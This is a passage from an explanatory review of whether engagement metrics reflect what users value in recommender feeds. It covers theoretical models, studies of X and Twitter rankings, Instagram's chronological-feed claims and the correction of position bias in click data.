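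- p, the moreishness, is the probability that an item appeals to system 1, so that the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave.

A session has two phases. While system 2 is interested, the user sees an average of 1/(1 − q) items and gains v̄ − W from each. After that, the user would like to stop but stays until an item fails to appeal to system 1. This adds an average of p/(1 − p) items, each of which costs W in lost time. So for a user who opens the app:

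expected utility = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected engagement = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

System 2 foresees all this and doesn't open the app if the expected utility is negative. The table shows the formulas' results for five feeds, using invented values and W = 1.

| Feed | v̄ | q | p | Items per session | Utility per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Holds interest longer | 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
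| More moreish | 3 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| As moreish as the user will accept | 3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Padded | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |

Three of the changes raise the average session from two items to five. One of them more than doubles the user's utility and the other two reduce it, but a company that measures session length sees the same improvement from all three. If the company keeps increasing moreishness, engagement rises to six items, at which point the user gains nothing from visiting. Any further increase makes the user quit, and engagement drops to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a company can change only moreishness, the setting with the highest engagement always leaves the user with a utility of zero.

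Moreishness is not always bad, because more gripping items may also be better. Suppose an item's value rises with its moreishness, so that v̄ = 3 + 2p, with q still at 0.5. As p goes from 0 to 0.5, utility rises from 4 to 5, and engagement rises too. Beyond that point, engagement keeps rising to a peak of about 9.5 items when p is 0.88, but utility falls and is zero by then.

Kleinberg and colleagues show that if the feed with the highest engagement is worse for the user than the best feed available, it must either be more moreish or have a longer span and a lower value. The padded feed in the table is an example of the second case, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. The user stays willingly, not on impulse, because the task isn't finished. Engagement would therefore not be a safe measure even if people felt no temptation.

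The model also identifies conditions under which maximising engagement works well. If no item is very moreish (p never exceeds a small number α) and all items have nearly the same value (v̄ stays within β of some figure v₀), the user loses at most

2β × (engagement with the best feed) + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

With v₀ = 3, β = 0.1, α = 0.05 and sessions of four items on the best feed, the loss is at most 0.96 out of a utility of about 8. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that behaviour may be a good guide for calculus tutorials, since the most-viewed tutorial might be the best.

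Return visits carry information that session length lacks, because system 2 decides whether to open the app. But a visit shows only that the user expects the session to be better than nothing. For this user, a retention reward like Pinterest's would rate the feed worth 10 and the feed worth 1 equally, because both would bring the user back. Retention can be more informative across a population, because people differ in W and those with better things to do stop visiting first. Longer sessions among a shrinking group of visitors therefore suggest that a feed has become more moreish.

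These results depend on strong simplifications. The model assumes that every item comes from the same distribution, that the feed doesn't adapt during the session, and that the user accurately predicts how much a visit will be worth. It also leaves out habit formation, although Kleinberg and colleagues cite research suggesting that habit may play a major role in overuse. The model therefore shows that engagement can rise while welfare falls, but not how often this happens. The field studies that compare engagement with people's own judgments address that question.

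### Temptation and the alternatives

If engagement misleads, recommending whatever is best for people instead can also fail. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025) explain why in *Recommendation and Temptation*. One of them ordered the nearly four-hour *Lawrence of Arabia* as a first DVD from Netflix, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight.

Their model gives each item two properties for each user: enrichment, which is what the user really gets from it, and temptation, which is its immediate pull. The user picks the option with the highest choice score:

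choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1 and is lower for more impulsive people. The options always include something outside the platform. In this example λ is 0.4 and the other figures are invented.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long documentary | 9 | 2 | 4.8 |
| Sitcom | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Outside option: scrolling through another app | 1 | 8 | 5.2 |
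| Outside option: sitting idle on a plane | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Outside option: revising for an exam | 10 | 1 | 4.6 |

On an ordinary evening, a service that recommends only the documentary loses the user to the other app, where they get an enrichment of 1. If it recommends the sitcom, they get 6. On the plane, the user would get 9 if the service offered only the documentary, but if it also offers the sitcom, they pick that and get 6. The night before an exam, either recommendation draws the user away from revision, so the best slate is empty.

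Anwar and colleagues prove that if the platform knows all these values and how often each outside option comes up, it does best by recommending, in each round, the available item with the highest expected enrichment for the user, allowing for the chance that the user picks the outside option instead. In simulations and on MovieLens, a public set of film ratings, their method did better than recommenders that treated behaviour as a direct measure of what users want and those that recommended only enriching items. To estimate enrichment from real data, they assume that people give it more weight when they rate something than when they choose it. That is plausible, but it means the method needs explicit feedback, and ratings contain errors. They also say the model suits services like Netflix and YouTube better than social feeds, where people take in a post almost as soon as it appears.

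Users might be able to solve the problem themselves by ignoring what they don't want more of, and *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) calculates how often they would have to do so. In this extension of the two-selves model, system 2 decides whether to start an item and system 1 decides how long to stay. Suppose a tempting item holds a user for ten minutes on average and a rewarding one for four. The user has to refuse the tempting item more than 60% of the time before the algorithm gets more viewing time from recommending the rewarding one, because 40% of ten minutes is four. The user also gives up whatever small pleasure each refused item would have brought.

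Steering the algorithm therefore benefits only users who look far enough ahead. The others get a feed that suits the algorithm's objective. Shirali finds that even a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click with no other benefit, can greatly reduce how far ahead users need to look. They can then convey strong disinterest without refusing the item.

### Engagement and strength of preference

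The results so far mostly concern people who choose badly by their own standards. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, assume that users always choose the option with the highest utility, and find that maximising engagement can still greatly reduce their utility. The problem is premise 3, that more engagement means a stronger preference.

In their model, a platform shows two items at a time, and the user takes one or neither. Popular items are worth about 1 to everyone. Niche items are worth −1 to most people and a great deal to a few. If one user in a hundred loves the niche, it is worth 99 to that user. The platform doesn't know in advance which users love the niche.

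When a platform offers two popular items, users take one of them about 84% of the time. Finding an enthusiast for a niche item can raise that person's engagement only from 84% to nearly 100%, even though it raises their utility from about 1.9 to about 99. Replacing one popular item with a niche item lowers everyone else's engagement to about 76% until the platform stops testing the niche item on them. If enthusiasts are rare enough, the policy that maximises engagement never shows a niche item to anyone.

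Besbes and colleagues compare this with a policy that starts with one item of each kind and stops offering the niche kind to users who don't take it up. For a platform that gives the next interaction 99% of the weight of the current one, the mixed policy lowers engagement by 0.12% and raises utility by 53%. For a platform that gives weight only to the current interaction, it lowers engagement by 10.6% and raises utility by 29%.

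The 53% gain follows largely from how the model defines the niche. An extra 99 in utility for one user in a hundred averages about 1 per user, on a base of 1.86. The model assumes that rarer tastes are proportionally stronger, so this average gain stays about the same however rare the enthusiasts are. Simulations with other distributions of taste also showed substantial gains in utility for little engagement. More generally, a click counts once whether the person is mildly interested or delighted, so a platform may be able to help some users a lot with hardly any change in its metrics.

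### Value as a hidden variable

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, keep the behavioural data but change what the recommender maximises. They treat value as a latent variable, which influences what people do but is not observed. V is 1 if a person values an item and 0 if not. The score is P(V = 1 | behaviours), the probability that the person values the item given everything they did with it. This score replaces the hand-set weights for clicks, replies and other actions.

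To calculate the probability, the designer must assume how one behaviour, called the anchor, relates to value. Milli and colleagues applied the method to Twitter notifications that recommended tweets. Their anchor was pressing "See less often" on a notification, which they assumed nobody did if they valued it.

In this method, an anchor must meet three conditions. It must depend on value regardless of what else the person did. It must not cause any of the other recorded behaviours. Once someone has used the anchor, the actions that led up to it must provide no further information about value.

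A simplified example with invented figures shows how an anchor works. Suppose people press "See less often" on 1% of all notifications, and that they value half of all notifications (Milli and colleagues also start from one half). All the presses fall on the other half, so the rate there must be 2%. If people press the button on only 0.2% of the notifications they reply to, then they did not value 0.2/2, or 10%, of those. A notification that gets a reply therefore has a 90% chance of being one they value.

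The calculation goes wrong if the chance of pressing the button depends on something besides value. Suppose people press it on 1.8% of the notifications they open. Dividing by 2% gives an estimate that they don't value 90% of what they open. But people often have to read a tweet before they can judge it, so they may be more likely to press the button after opening the notification. If they press it on 6% of the opened notifications that they don't value, the correct figure is 1.8/6, or 30%.

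Milli and colleagues ran into this problem. When their model had no link from opening to the button, most behaviours appeared to be evidence against value, and a click lowered the probability of value from 0.5 to 0.316. With the link, a click raised it to 0.652. The full model also estimated probabilities of 0.772 for watching a video, 0.836 for following a link and 0.932 for replying.

The model also captured combinations that a weighted sum with fixed weights would miss. A long time in the app indicated value with probability 0.906 if the person had come in through the notification on their phone, but only 0.641 if they had clicked the notification while already in the app.

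These figures depend on the anchor and also on an assumption about how many notifications people valued. To estimate how opening a notification relates to value, the team compared notifications sent at random with those chosen by Twitter's algorithm, and assumed that people valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. As they acknowledge, an algorithm trained to get clicks will get more clicks for reasons other than value, so this comparison can bring back some of the old assumption that engagement equals value.

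The anchor is also limited because it detects what people reject, not what they regret or can't resist. Someone who replies angrily to every provocation and never presses "See less often" will make replies look like strong evidence of value. Milli and colleagues considered using likes as a positive anchor and saw a similar difficulty, since people also like a tweet to bookmark it or to end a conversation. Besbes and colleagues point out that the method estimates whether a person values an item but not how much.

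Milli and colleagues checked whether their estimates had the order they expected, for example that a like was stronger evidence of value than a click. They did not judge the measure by engagement because it was supposed to differ from engagement. The standards they take from educational and psychological testing would also require evidence that the recorded behaviours cover enough of what "value" means, that people act for the reasons the designer supposes, that the measure agrees with outside evidence such as surveys, and that using it has good results. They describe how a platform could gather this evidence but leave that work for later. They showed that the method gives sensible-looking answers at Twitter's scale, but left open whether people would agree with those answers.

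### Well-being and the risk of paternalism

Even a perfect measure of preference would not establish premise 4, that people are better off when they get what they prefer. Lyngs and colleagues set out three philosophical accounts of what makes a life go well. According to desire-satisfaction theories, a person's life goes well when their desires are fulfilled, which is close to premise 4. Hedonists think that pleasant experience makes a life go well, and half an hour of infuriating posts can be engaging without being pleasant. According to objective-list theories, some things are worth having or doing whether or not a person wants them. Common examples are friendship, health and knowledge.

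Defenders of desire satisfaction usually concede that fulfilling a misguided desire does a person little good. So the account most favourable to premise 4 supports it for considered preferences, but much less for late-night impulses. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and challenges the assumption that preferences adequately represent human values. One person's preferences also don't determine what is good for the other people a feed affects.

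If behaviour can mislead and preferences can be misguided, a company might instead give people what is good for them. The objection is that this is paternalism, which means interfering with people's choices for their own good. Lyngs and colleagues set out the dispute in a fictional meeting at a technology company that has to choose one metric. The firm's information architect argues that if people spend every spare second on cat videos, the company should supply cat videos, because nobody else is entitled to decide what they should value. He dismisses steering users towards poetry as imposing the taste of a college-educated elite.

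His worry has a precedent. In the 1960s Warren Teitelman designed software on the principle "Do What I Mean", which corrected what users typed to what they had probably intended. Critics complained that its corrections matched what Teitelman would have meant instead of what the user meant.

The objection also applies to the two-selves model, which stipulates that system 2's preferences are the user's real preferences. That is reasonable for a smoker who is trying to quit, but less clearly so for a nurse who watches two hours of silly videos after a long shift and says in a survey that she ought to read more novels. Her answer may reflect the kind of person she thinks she should be more than what she would enjoy, and the videos may be the rest she needs.

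The other characters struggle to find something better than behaviour. The user researcher proposes minimising the regret people feel when they review how they spent their time. The company's ethicist answers that people might have regretted the alternative even more, and that those with no regrets may not know what they missed. She would rather rely on the experience of similar but older users, or on a philosophy or religion that each user chooses. Even the architect doesn't trust behaviour alone. He proposes maximising engagement and occasionally asking people whether they are doing what they most want to do, given their options.

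His appeal to neutrality is the weakest part of his case. Ekstrand and Willemsen observe that sales, engagement and click-through rates are all value judgments about what makes a recommendation good. A feed has to put something first, and a company that ranks by watch time has decided that ten minutes of one video are worth as much as ten minutes of any other. The paternalism objection is a good reason not to replace people's choices with a designer's ideals, but a much weaker reason not to give weight to what people say they want, because the company would still be deferring to the user.

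Kleinberg and colleagues recommend that a company act like a host who keeps refilling the salad and is more careful with the crisps, rather than one who bans them. They warn against simply minimising the time people regret, since a person who never visits has nothing to regret. They also suggest a test that doesn't require the company to decide which content is worthwhile. If more and more people choose to add break reminders to their feeds while the company optimises for engagement, it can infer that the extra engagement leaves users worse off.

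## Studies comparing engagement with what users say they value

In the two-selves model, engagement can rise while users become worse off. To find out whether this happens on real platforms, researchers need to compare what people say they value with what those same people did, or with what a feed trained on behaviour showed them. Participants in a 2026 study of X answered questions about their values in general, while those in a 2025 study of Twitter answered questions about individual posts.

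### Personal values and X's feed

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz treats values as lasting beliefs about what is desirable, and holds that people largely share the same values but rank them differently. His theory arranges values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite. *ValuesML*, a paper on detecting values in news and political manifestos, describes two main oppositions. Self-transcendence (concern for other people and for nature) opposes self-enhancement (power and achievement), and conservation (tradition, conformity and security) opposes openness to change. Schwartz's original theory had ten values, and his refined version has 19.

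Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, used the 19 values to compare people with their feeds. They recruited 715 Americans who were active on X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. A browser extension collected each person's For You feed and the posts from accounts they followed. A language model trained on human judgments labelled the values each post expressed. For each value, the team estimated whether expressing it made a post more or less likely to be promoted in the For You feed, using only posts from followed accounts.

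X's algorithm promoted posts that expressed conservation values (coefficient 0.133) and, less strongly, openness to change (0.034). It demoted posts that expressed self-enhancement (−0.036) and self-transcendence (−0.054). Among the individual values, it promoted rule conformity, societal security and tradition the most, and those it demoted included caring and dependability.

To measure how well this suited each user, Epstein and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two rankings of the same n things:

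ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a value's place in one ranking and its place in the other. The result is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one reverses the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. To simplify, suppose people ranked only the four groups of values. X promotes them in the order conservation, openness to change, self-enhancement, self-transcendence. An invented user who ranks them self-transcendence, openness to change, conservation, self-enhancement has differences of 3, 0, 2 and 1. The squares add up to 14, so ρ is 1 − (6 × 14)/60, or −0.4. X's order better matches the values of a second invented user, who puts conservation first, followed by self-transcendence, openness to change and self-enhancement, and has a ρ of 0.4.

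With all 19 values included, the average correlation between users' own values and those in posts from the accounts they followed was 0.302, with no difference between the parties. The average correlation between users' own values and those in the posts the algorithm promoted from those accounts was −0.150. The table shows the results by party.

| Compared with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
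|---|---|---|
| Values that X's algorithm promoted | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| The same, in a replication | −0.199 | 0.037 |
| Values that users thought it promoted | 0.031 | 0.162 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

The average correlation of −0.150 is weak, meaning the feed ran only slightly against the typical user's ranking, though the narrow confidence interval (−0.169 to −0.132) suggests the result is unlikely to be due to chance. The preregistered replication again found a gap between Democrats and Republicans, but the figure for Republicans changed from slightly negative to slightly positive. The evidence that X's feed suited Democrats' values less than Republicans' is therefore stronger than the evidence that it worked against everyone's values.

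A person's ranking of values is also an indirect guide to what they want from a feed, since someone who ranks caring first may use X to follow football. Letting people choose the values used to rank their feeds gives better evidence. When participants in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) did this, the new order was uncorrelated with the engagement-based one.

### Replies as a possible cause

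The lower rows of the table come from what participants did on X in the 24 hours after the team collected their feeds. People liked and reposted posts that fitted their values. Replies fitted less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. Epstein and colleagues suggest that this may explain the feed. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded engagement, but Twitter's 2023 formula gave a predicted reply 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A Democrat who argued with posts she disliked would then see more of them, and argue more. (X has since changed its reply weights.)

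This explanation rests on little data. The team recorded 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. Only about 65 of these (6.8%) were replies, divided between supporters of both parties and people who support neither. Epstein told 404 Media that the study was observational, and the paper calls for a causal test with more data. X could run one by lowering the weight of replies for a random group of users and checking whether their feeds moved closer to their values.

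The gap between the parties could also arise even if nobody replied to posts. An algorithm that promotes tradition and conformity for everyone will better suit people who value them than people who don't, as the invented users above show. Epstein told 404 Media that X may simply have more right-wing content. His team's data fit this explanation, because the total likes, reposts and replies that posts received from all users favoured values closer to those of Republicans.

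*Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), overstates the evidence. It reports that people are more likely to react to posts they disagree with than to posts they agree with. But likes and reposts made up 93% of the recorded engagement, and on average they went to posts that matched users' values. The results give companies a reason to distrust replies as a sign of what users value, and some reason to trust likes and reposts.

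### Ratings of individual tweets

Smitha Milli, who had earlier proposed inferring value from the "See less often" button, later led a study that asked users directly, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025). In February 2023, the team collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 US Twitter users: the first ten that Twitter's algorithm would have shown them and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. Participants rated the tweets in shuffled order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one on Twitter. The team had preregistered its hypotheses and analysis. In an earlier version of the paper, the team reported finding almost no previous studies of how well ranking algorithms satisfied users' stated preferences.

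The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations of the chronological results.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
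| Reader wants to see such tweets: all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets: political tweets only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own randomised tests had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site than a chronological feed did. Users also said they slightly preferred the algorithm's selection of tweets overall, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological feed's selection. A team measuring only time spent would have seen an improvement and missed users' preference about political tweets.

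Because each participant rated tweets from both feeds, differences between people can't explain these results. The results are good evidence of what the algorithm selected at that moment, but weaker evidence of its long-term effects, partly because Twitter's algorithm had already influenced whom users followed and what they tweeted. Participants also had to rate tweets they might have scrolled past. They were younger than Twitter's users as a whole and more often Democrats (56%, compared with 43% of Twitter users in a 2020 national election survey).

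Milli and colleagues then used the ratings to build a third feed. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted tweets like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not want them, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets of about twenty, breaking ties at random. This feed contained more happiness and less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and political hostility than the algorithm's feed.

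Much of the political improvement came from showing readers fewer tweets from their political opponents. Compared with Twitter's algorithm, the feed had less hostility towards readers' own side but about as much towards their opponents, and readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly. Breaking ties against hostile tweets instead of at random reduced hostility sharply without increasing the share of tweets from the reader's own side, so this small addition to the rule may avoid the problem.

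This part of the study was exploratory. The third feed could draw on only about twenty tweets, half of which an engagement algorithm had picked. If few were civil tweets from the other side, readers had little chance to ask for more. Nobody used the third feed, so the study can't show whether people would have stayed with it or been happier after a month.

### News quality and the depth of videos

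Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, compared what 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 engaged with and what they said they wanted to see. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts in a mock feed and react as they normally would. They then saw eight other posts of the same types and divided ten coins among them according to how much they wanted such posts in an ideal news feed. They gave significantly more coins to posts from high-quality sources but didn't engage with those sources significantly more. For news outlets, the study measured quality mainly by reliability ratings from the company NewsGuard.

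In interviews, the participants each picked and ordered posts for one of three imaginary users: a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative. The feeds they made had less in common with a ranking by engagement than random selections did. The engagement ranking was crude, since it was based on the total reactions each post had received on Facebook and was not tailored to the imaginary user.

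Kim and colleagues wanted to learn how people explain the gap between coins and clicks, so they excluded four people who showed no gap. Their study therefore can't show how common the gap is, but it does show how users can experience it. One participant described liking a conspiracy post once and then getting a flood of similar ones.

Unlike the third Twitter feed, the feeds these participants made were about as politically mixed as the engagement ranking. The difference may come from the task. People designing a feed for a stranger from a deliberately balanced set of posts are likely to think about what a good feed should contain, while people rating tweets for themselves can reject the ones that annoy them. Both tasks collect stated preferences, but the recommenders trained on each would differ.

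In *Content Depth Matters in Short-Video Recommendation*, Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared engagement with the depth of a video's content, a quality they consider important. They did not ask users what they wanted. On their scale, a video that mainly offers humour or spectacle scores 0, one that shows how to do something scores 3, and one that builds a general principle scores 6. A language model scored about 150,000 short videos from their captions, categories and transcripts. It matched human raters' scores exactly about 78% of the time.

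The team then trained 13 research recommenders on a week of logs from 10,000 people. It measured engagement by recall, the share of the videos a person later interacted with that the recommender had ranked in its top 20. On the full dataset, recall ranged from 1.64% to 2.65%, compared with 0.02% for random recommendations. Average depth, converted to a scale from 0 to 100, ranged from 6.70 to 7.59, compared with 6.59 for random recommendations.

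The baseline in Deng and colleagues' study doesn't support their conclusion that the recommenders consistently favor shallow videos. All 13 recommended slightly deeper videos than chance would on the full dataset, and eight did so on a smaller sample. The lists are shallow because most of the videos are shallow or were counted as 0 for lack of a usable transcript. The results do show that a recommender can become about 80 to 130 times better than chance at predicting what people will watch while hardly changing the depth of what it recommends. They don't show whether those people wanted deeper videos. The test also used recorded data and research models, so it doesn't measure how a commercial feed affects its users.

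### Political attitudes outside the metrics

A feed can also change things that neither an engagement metric nor a question about individual posts would detect. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned US users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026), and 4,965 people completed the experiment. Among those who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, those who switched were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.

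Random assignment makes this a causal result, though only for people who had been using the chronological feed, about a quarter of the sample. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues explain the difference by showing that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. This complicates studies that use followed accounts as a baseline, since those accounts partly reflect earlier recommendations. Despite the rise in engagement, neither switch had a significant effect on life satisfaction.

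### Evidence that engagement and satisfaction go together

At a press briefing in Australia on 10 September 2026, Instagram head Adam Mosseri said that when people switch to a chronological feed, engagement can fall by as much as 50% and satisfaction scores also drop sharply (Constantin, 2026, *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*). He attributed this to companies, brands and publishers filling the chronological feed and drowning out creators and friends. He also said that people "spend a lot less time on the platform", a remark that Schoon (2026), in *Instagram chief thinks a chronological feed is 'much worse'*, found telling.

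Mosseri has an obvious interest in the matter, because Instagram's owner, Meta, sells advertising and earns more when people stay longer. Two days earlier, the Australian government had announced a plan to make platforms let users opt out of algorithmic recommendations (Reynoso, 2026, *Australia targets big tech with algorithm opt-out bill*). The briefing launched a series in which celebrities discuss how algorithms help them explore their interests (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram Chief warns against eliminating algorithms*). The communications minister, Annika Wells, later argued that platforms had optimised their feeds "for engagement and for attachment, not for well-being" (Hutchinson, 2026, *Australia’s proposed algorithmic opt-out gets pushback*).

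Constantin objects that Mosseri was really complaining about lost engagement, and that reducing engagement is the purpose of the Australian bill. That is a fair reply to the 50% figure, but not to the satisfaction scores. If Instagram got those scores by asking users, they are evidence of stated preference, and they are consistent with the engagement data. To judge them, outsiders would need to know whom Instagram asked, what the question was, how long the test lasted, and whether users chose the chronological feed or were assigned to it.

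Published research supports Mosseri on the direction of the change in engagement. Gauthier and colleagues cite a large experiment by academics and Meta during the 2020 US election, in which a chronological feed lowered engagement on Facebook and Instagram. The Twitter ratings offer a rough comparison for satisfaction. They favoured the algorithm by 0.06 standard deviations, a small difference in the direction Mosseri described. But the two measures are different, because people might rate individual posts almost equally and still find one feed much duller as a whole, especially on an app where they had come to rely on recommendations from accounts they don't follow.

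Switching to a chronological feed also changes several things at once. It removes posts from strangers, reorders the rest, and leaves people with a list of followed accounts that they built up while an algorithm was doing the sorting. Constantin adds that brands post so often because the ranked feed rewarded them for it. A short test would capture the unpleasant first weeks, before people had unfollowed the brands or the brands had adapted. So Mosseri may be right about what happens when Instagram turns ranking off, but that wouldn't show that engagement is the best thing to rank by. A feed built on people's stated preferences could satisfy them more than either the engagement-ranked feed or the chronological one.

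Whether engagement matches satisfaction may also depend on which kind of satisfaction a survey measures. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, a 2023 experiment, compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the recommendations based on their actual preferences, and they enjoyed them more. But they felt their time was better spent with the ones based on their ideal preferences, and they were more willing to pay for that service and to use it again. A company that asked users whether they enjoyed the recommendations would conclude that engagement and satisfaction agree, but it might conclude the opposite if it asked whether their time was well spent.

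Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens*, reports that a legal settlement requires Instagram to offer US teenagers a chronological feed without recommendations from December 2026. This may provide more evidence, but teenagers who choose the feed will probably differ from those who don't, so simply comparing the two groups won't isolate the feed's effect.

### How far the results extend

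*Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) found that for far-left participants, the algorithm boosted messages from far-left accounts they followed by 21.8%. This estimate is imprecise (95% interval 5% to 43%), as the audit had only 51 far-left participants. It may be compatible with the finding that X's feed suited Democrats badly, because the audit was earlier and classified authors by their politics instead of classifying posts by their values. An algorithm could promote a left-wing account's posts overall and still favour the ones that express values the reader ranks low.

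The measurements on X and Twitter come from 2023 and 2024, before X released its 2026 ranking code and weights, so they can't show how well today's For You feed fits users' values. The political direction of the results is even less likely to generalize. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the data scientist Walter Quattrociocchi points out that ranking by engagement could favour other political views elsewhere, depending on what local media and users produce. The 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no effect on political attitudes, but it only tested switching the algorithm off, which had no detectable effect on attitudes on X either.

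The reasoning about replies applies to any recommender that rewards an action people also use to object. The amount of unwanted material such a recommender promotes depends on how heavily it weights the action and how often people use it to object, which each platform would have to measure for itself. The Twitter ratings conflicted most clearly with engagement on political content, so there is little reason to expect an equally large gap on a service that recommends recipes or music.

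## How the interface shapes the behaviour that is measured

People's behaviour in an app depends on their tastes and the items, but also on where each item appears, how much effort an action takes and what happens if they do nothing. A logged action reflects the combined effects of all these factors. Engineers have a standard correction for the effect of an item's position, but only rougher remedies or none for most other effects of the interface.

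### Position and the examination model

People look at the top of a list more often than the bottom, so items at the top get more clicks even when they are no better. This is position bias. When someone doesn't click an item, as *Doubly-Robust Estimation for Correcting Position-Bias in Click Feedback* (2022) points out, nobody can tell from the log whether they rejected it or never looked at it. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) presented a correction for search results that applies to other ranked lists too. It rests on the examination model, which splits a click into two steps:

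P(click) = P(examined at this position) × P(relevant)

An item's relevance here is the probability that a person would click it if they looked at it. Suppose two items both have a relevance of 0.2, and people look at the first position with probability 0.9 and at a lower one with probability 0.3. The item in the first position gets a click rate of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and the other gets 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. A recommender that learned from the raw rates would treat the first item as three times as relevant, put it on top again and collect more of the same misleading evidence.

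Dividing each click rate by the examination probability corrects this, since 0.18/0.9 and 0.06/0.3 both equal 0.2. In training, engineers get the same result by weighting each click by one over the examination probability. If each item appears 1,000 times, the first gets 180 clicks that count about 1.11 each and the second gets 60 clicks that count about 3.33 each, so both total 200. *To Model or to Intervene* (2019) describes this method under its usual name, inverse propensity scoring.

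The large weights make the estimates noisy, because a stray click in the lower position counts three times as much as one at the top. A doubly robust estimator can reduce the noise by combining the weighted clicks with a separate model's predictions. Its estimates are right on average if either the examination probabilities or the predictions are accurate. Weighting cannot correct for items that no user had a chance to see.

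### One examination curve for everyone

To apply the correction, engineers need to know how likely people are to look at each position. *Correcting for Selection Bias in Learning-to-rank Systems* (2020) gives a simple formula for this:

P(examined at rank k) = (1/k)^η

η sets how strong the position bias is. At η = 0 people look at every position equally often, and at η = 1 they look at the third position a third as often as the first. The formula has no term for the person, the screen or the item.

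A curve that gives the average probability of looking at each position can be wrong for every user. Suppose, with invented figures, that half the people who get a list use a desktop computer and look at the lower position with probability 0.5. The other half use a phone, where that position is off the screen until they scroll, and look at it with probability 0.1. The average is 0.3, as before. Desktop users like chess posts and phone users like gardening posts, both with a relevance of 0.2. In the lower position, desktop users click on 10% of chess posts and phone users click on 2% of gardening posts. Dividing both rates by 0.3 gives relevances of 0.33 and 0.07, so the recommender overestimates the desktop users' interest and underestimates the phone users', making the first appear five times as strong as the second.

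Engineers can estimate a separate curve for phones, but they have to know which differences matter and have enough clicks from each group to measure them. Small errors may do little harm, since *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* found the method robust to somewhat inaccurate examination probabilities in its experiments.

Under the examination model, every click also counts as a sign of relevance. The correction therefore removes the advantage of a good position but not that of a misleading thumbnail, and it gives accidental taps the same weight as deliberate ones.

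### Hovering instead of clicking

Schnabel, Bennett and Joachims (2018), in *Improving Recommender Systems Beyond the Algorithm*, measured how much a small interface change alters feedback. They asked people to browse rows of film posters and choose something to watch now. In one version people saw a film's details by holding the mouse pointer over its poster, and in the other they had to click a button. The researchers counted clicks for details and hovers of at least two seconds as positive feedback, which a recommender could learn from. They analysed responses from 444 people. The table shows the average number of positive events per session.

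| Text shown with each poster | Click for details | Hover for details | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.34 | 4.93 | 48% |
| Year, genre and rating | 3.59 | 4.89 | 36% |

(The paper reports the increase as 32% and 27% because it divides by the larger number.) People browsed as many films and took as long to choose in both versions. An analyst who didn't know about the redesign might have concluded that people had become much more interested in the films.

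The extra events were useful data, because people gave similar ratings to the films they had hovered over for a long time and the films they had clicked. They also preferred hovering. But a worse interface could also produce more activity. With the hover version, people made an average of 11.09 hovers longer than half a second when they saw only posters and 8.55 when they also saw the text, though they preferred having the text. Schnabel and colleagues suggest that people without it were peeking at the descriptions. The extra hovers were mostly short, and the number of positive events didn't differ significantly.

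The experiment required a screen at least 1,024 pixels wide and loaded the film data in advance so that connection speed wouldn't matter. Those are sensible controls, but people outside a study have small screens and slow connections, and touchscreens usually have no pointer to hover with.

### Autoplay and endless feeds

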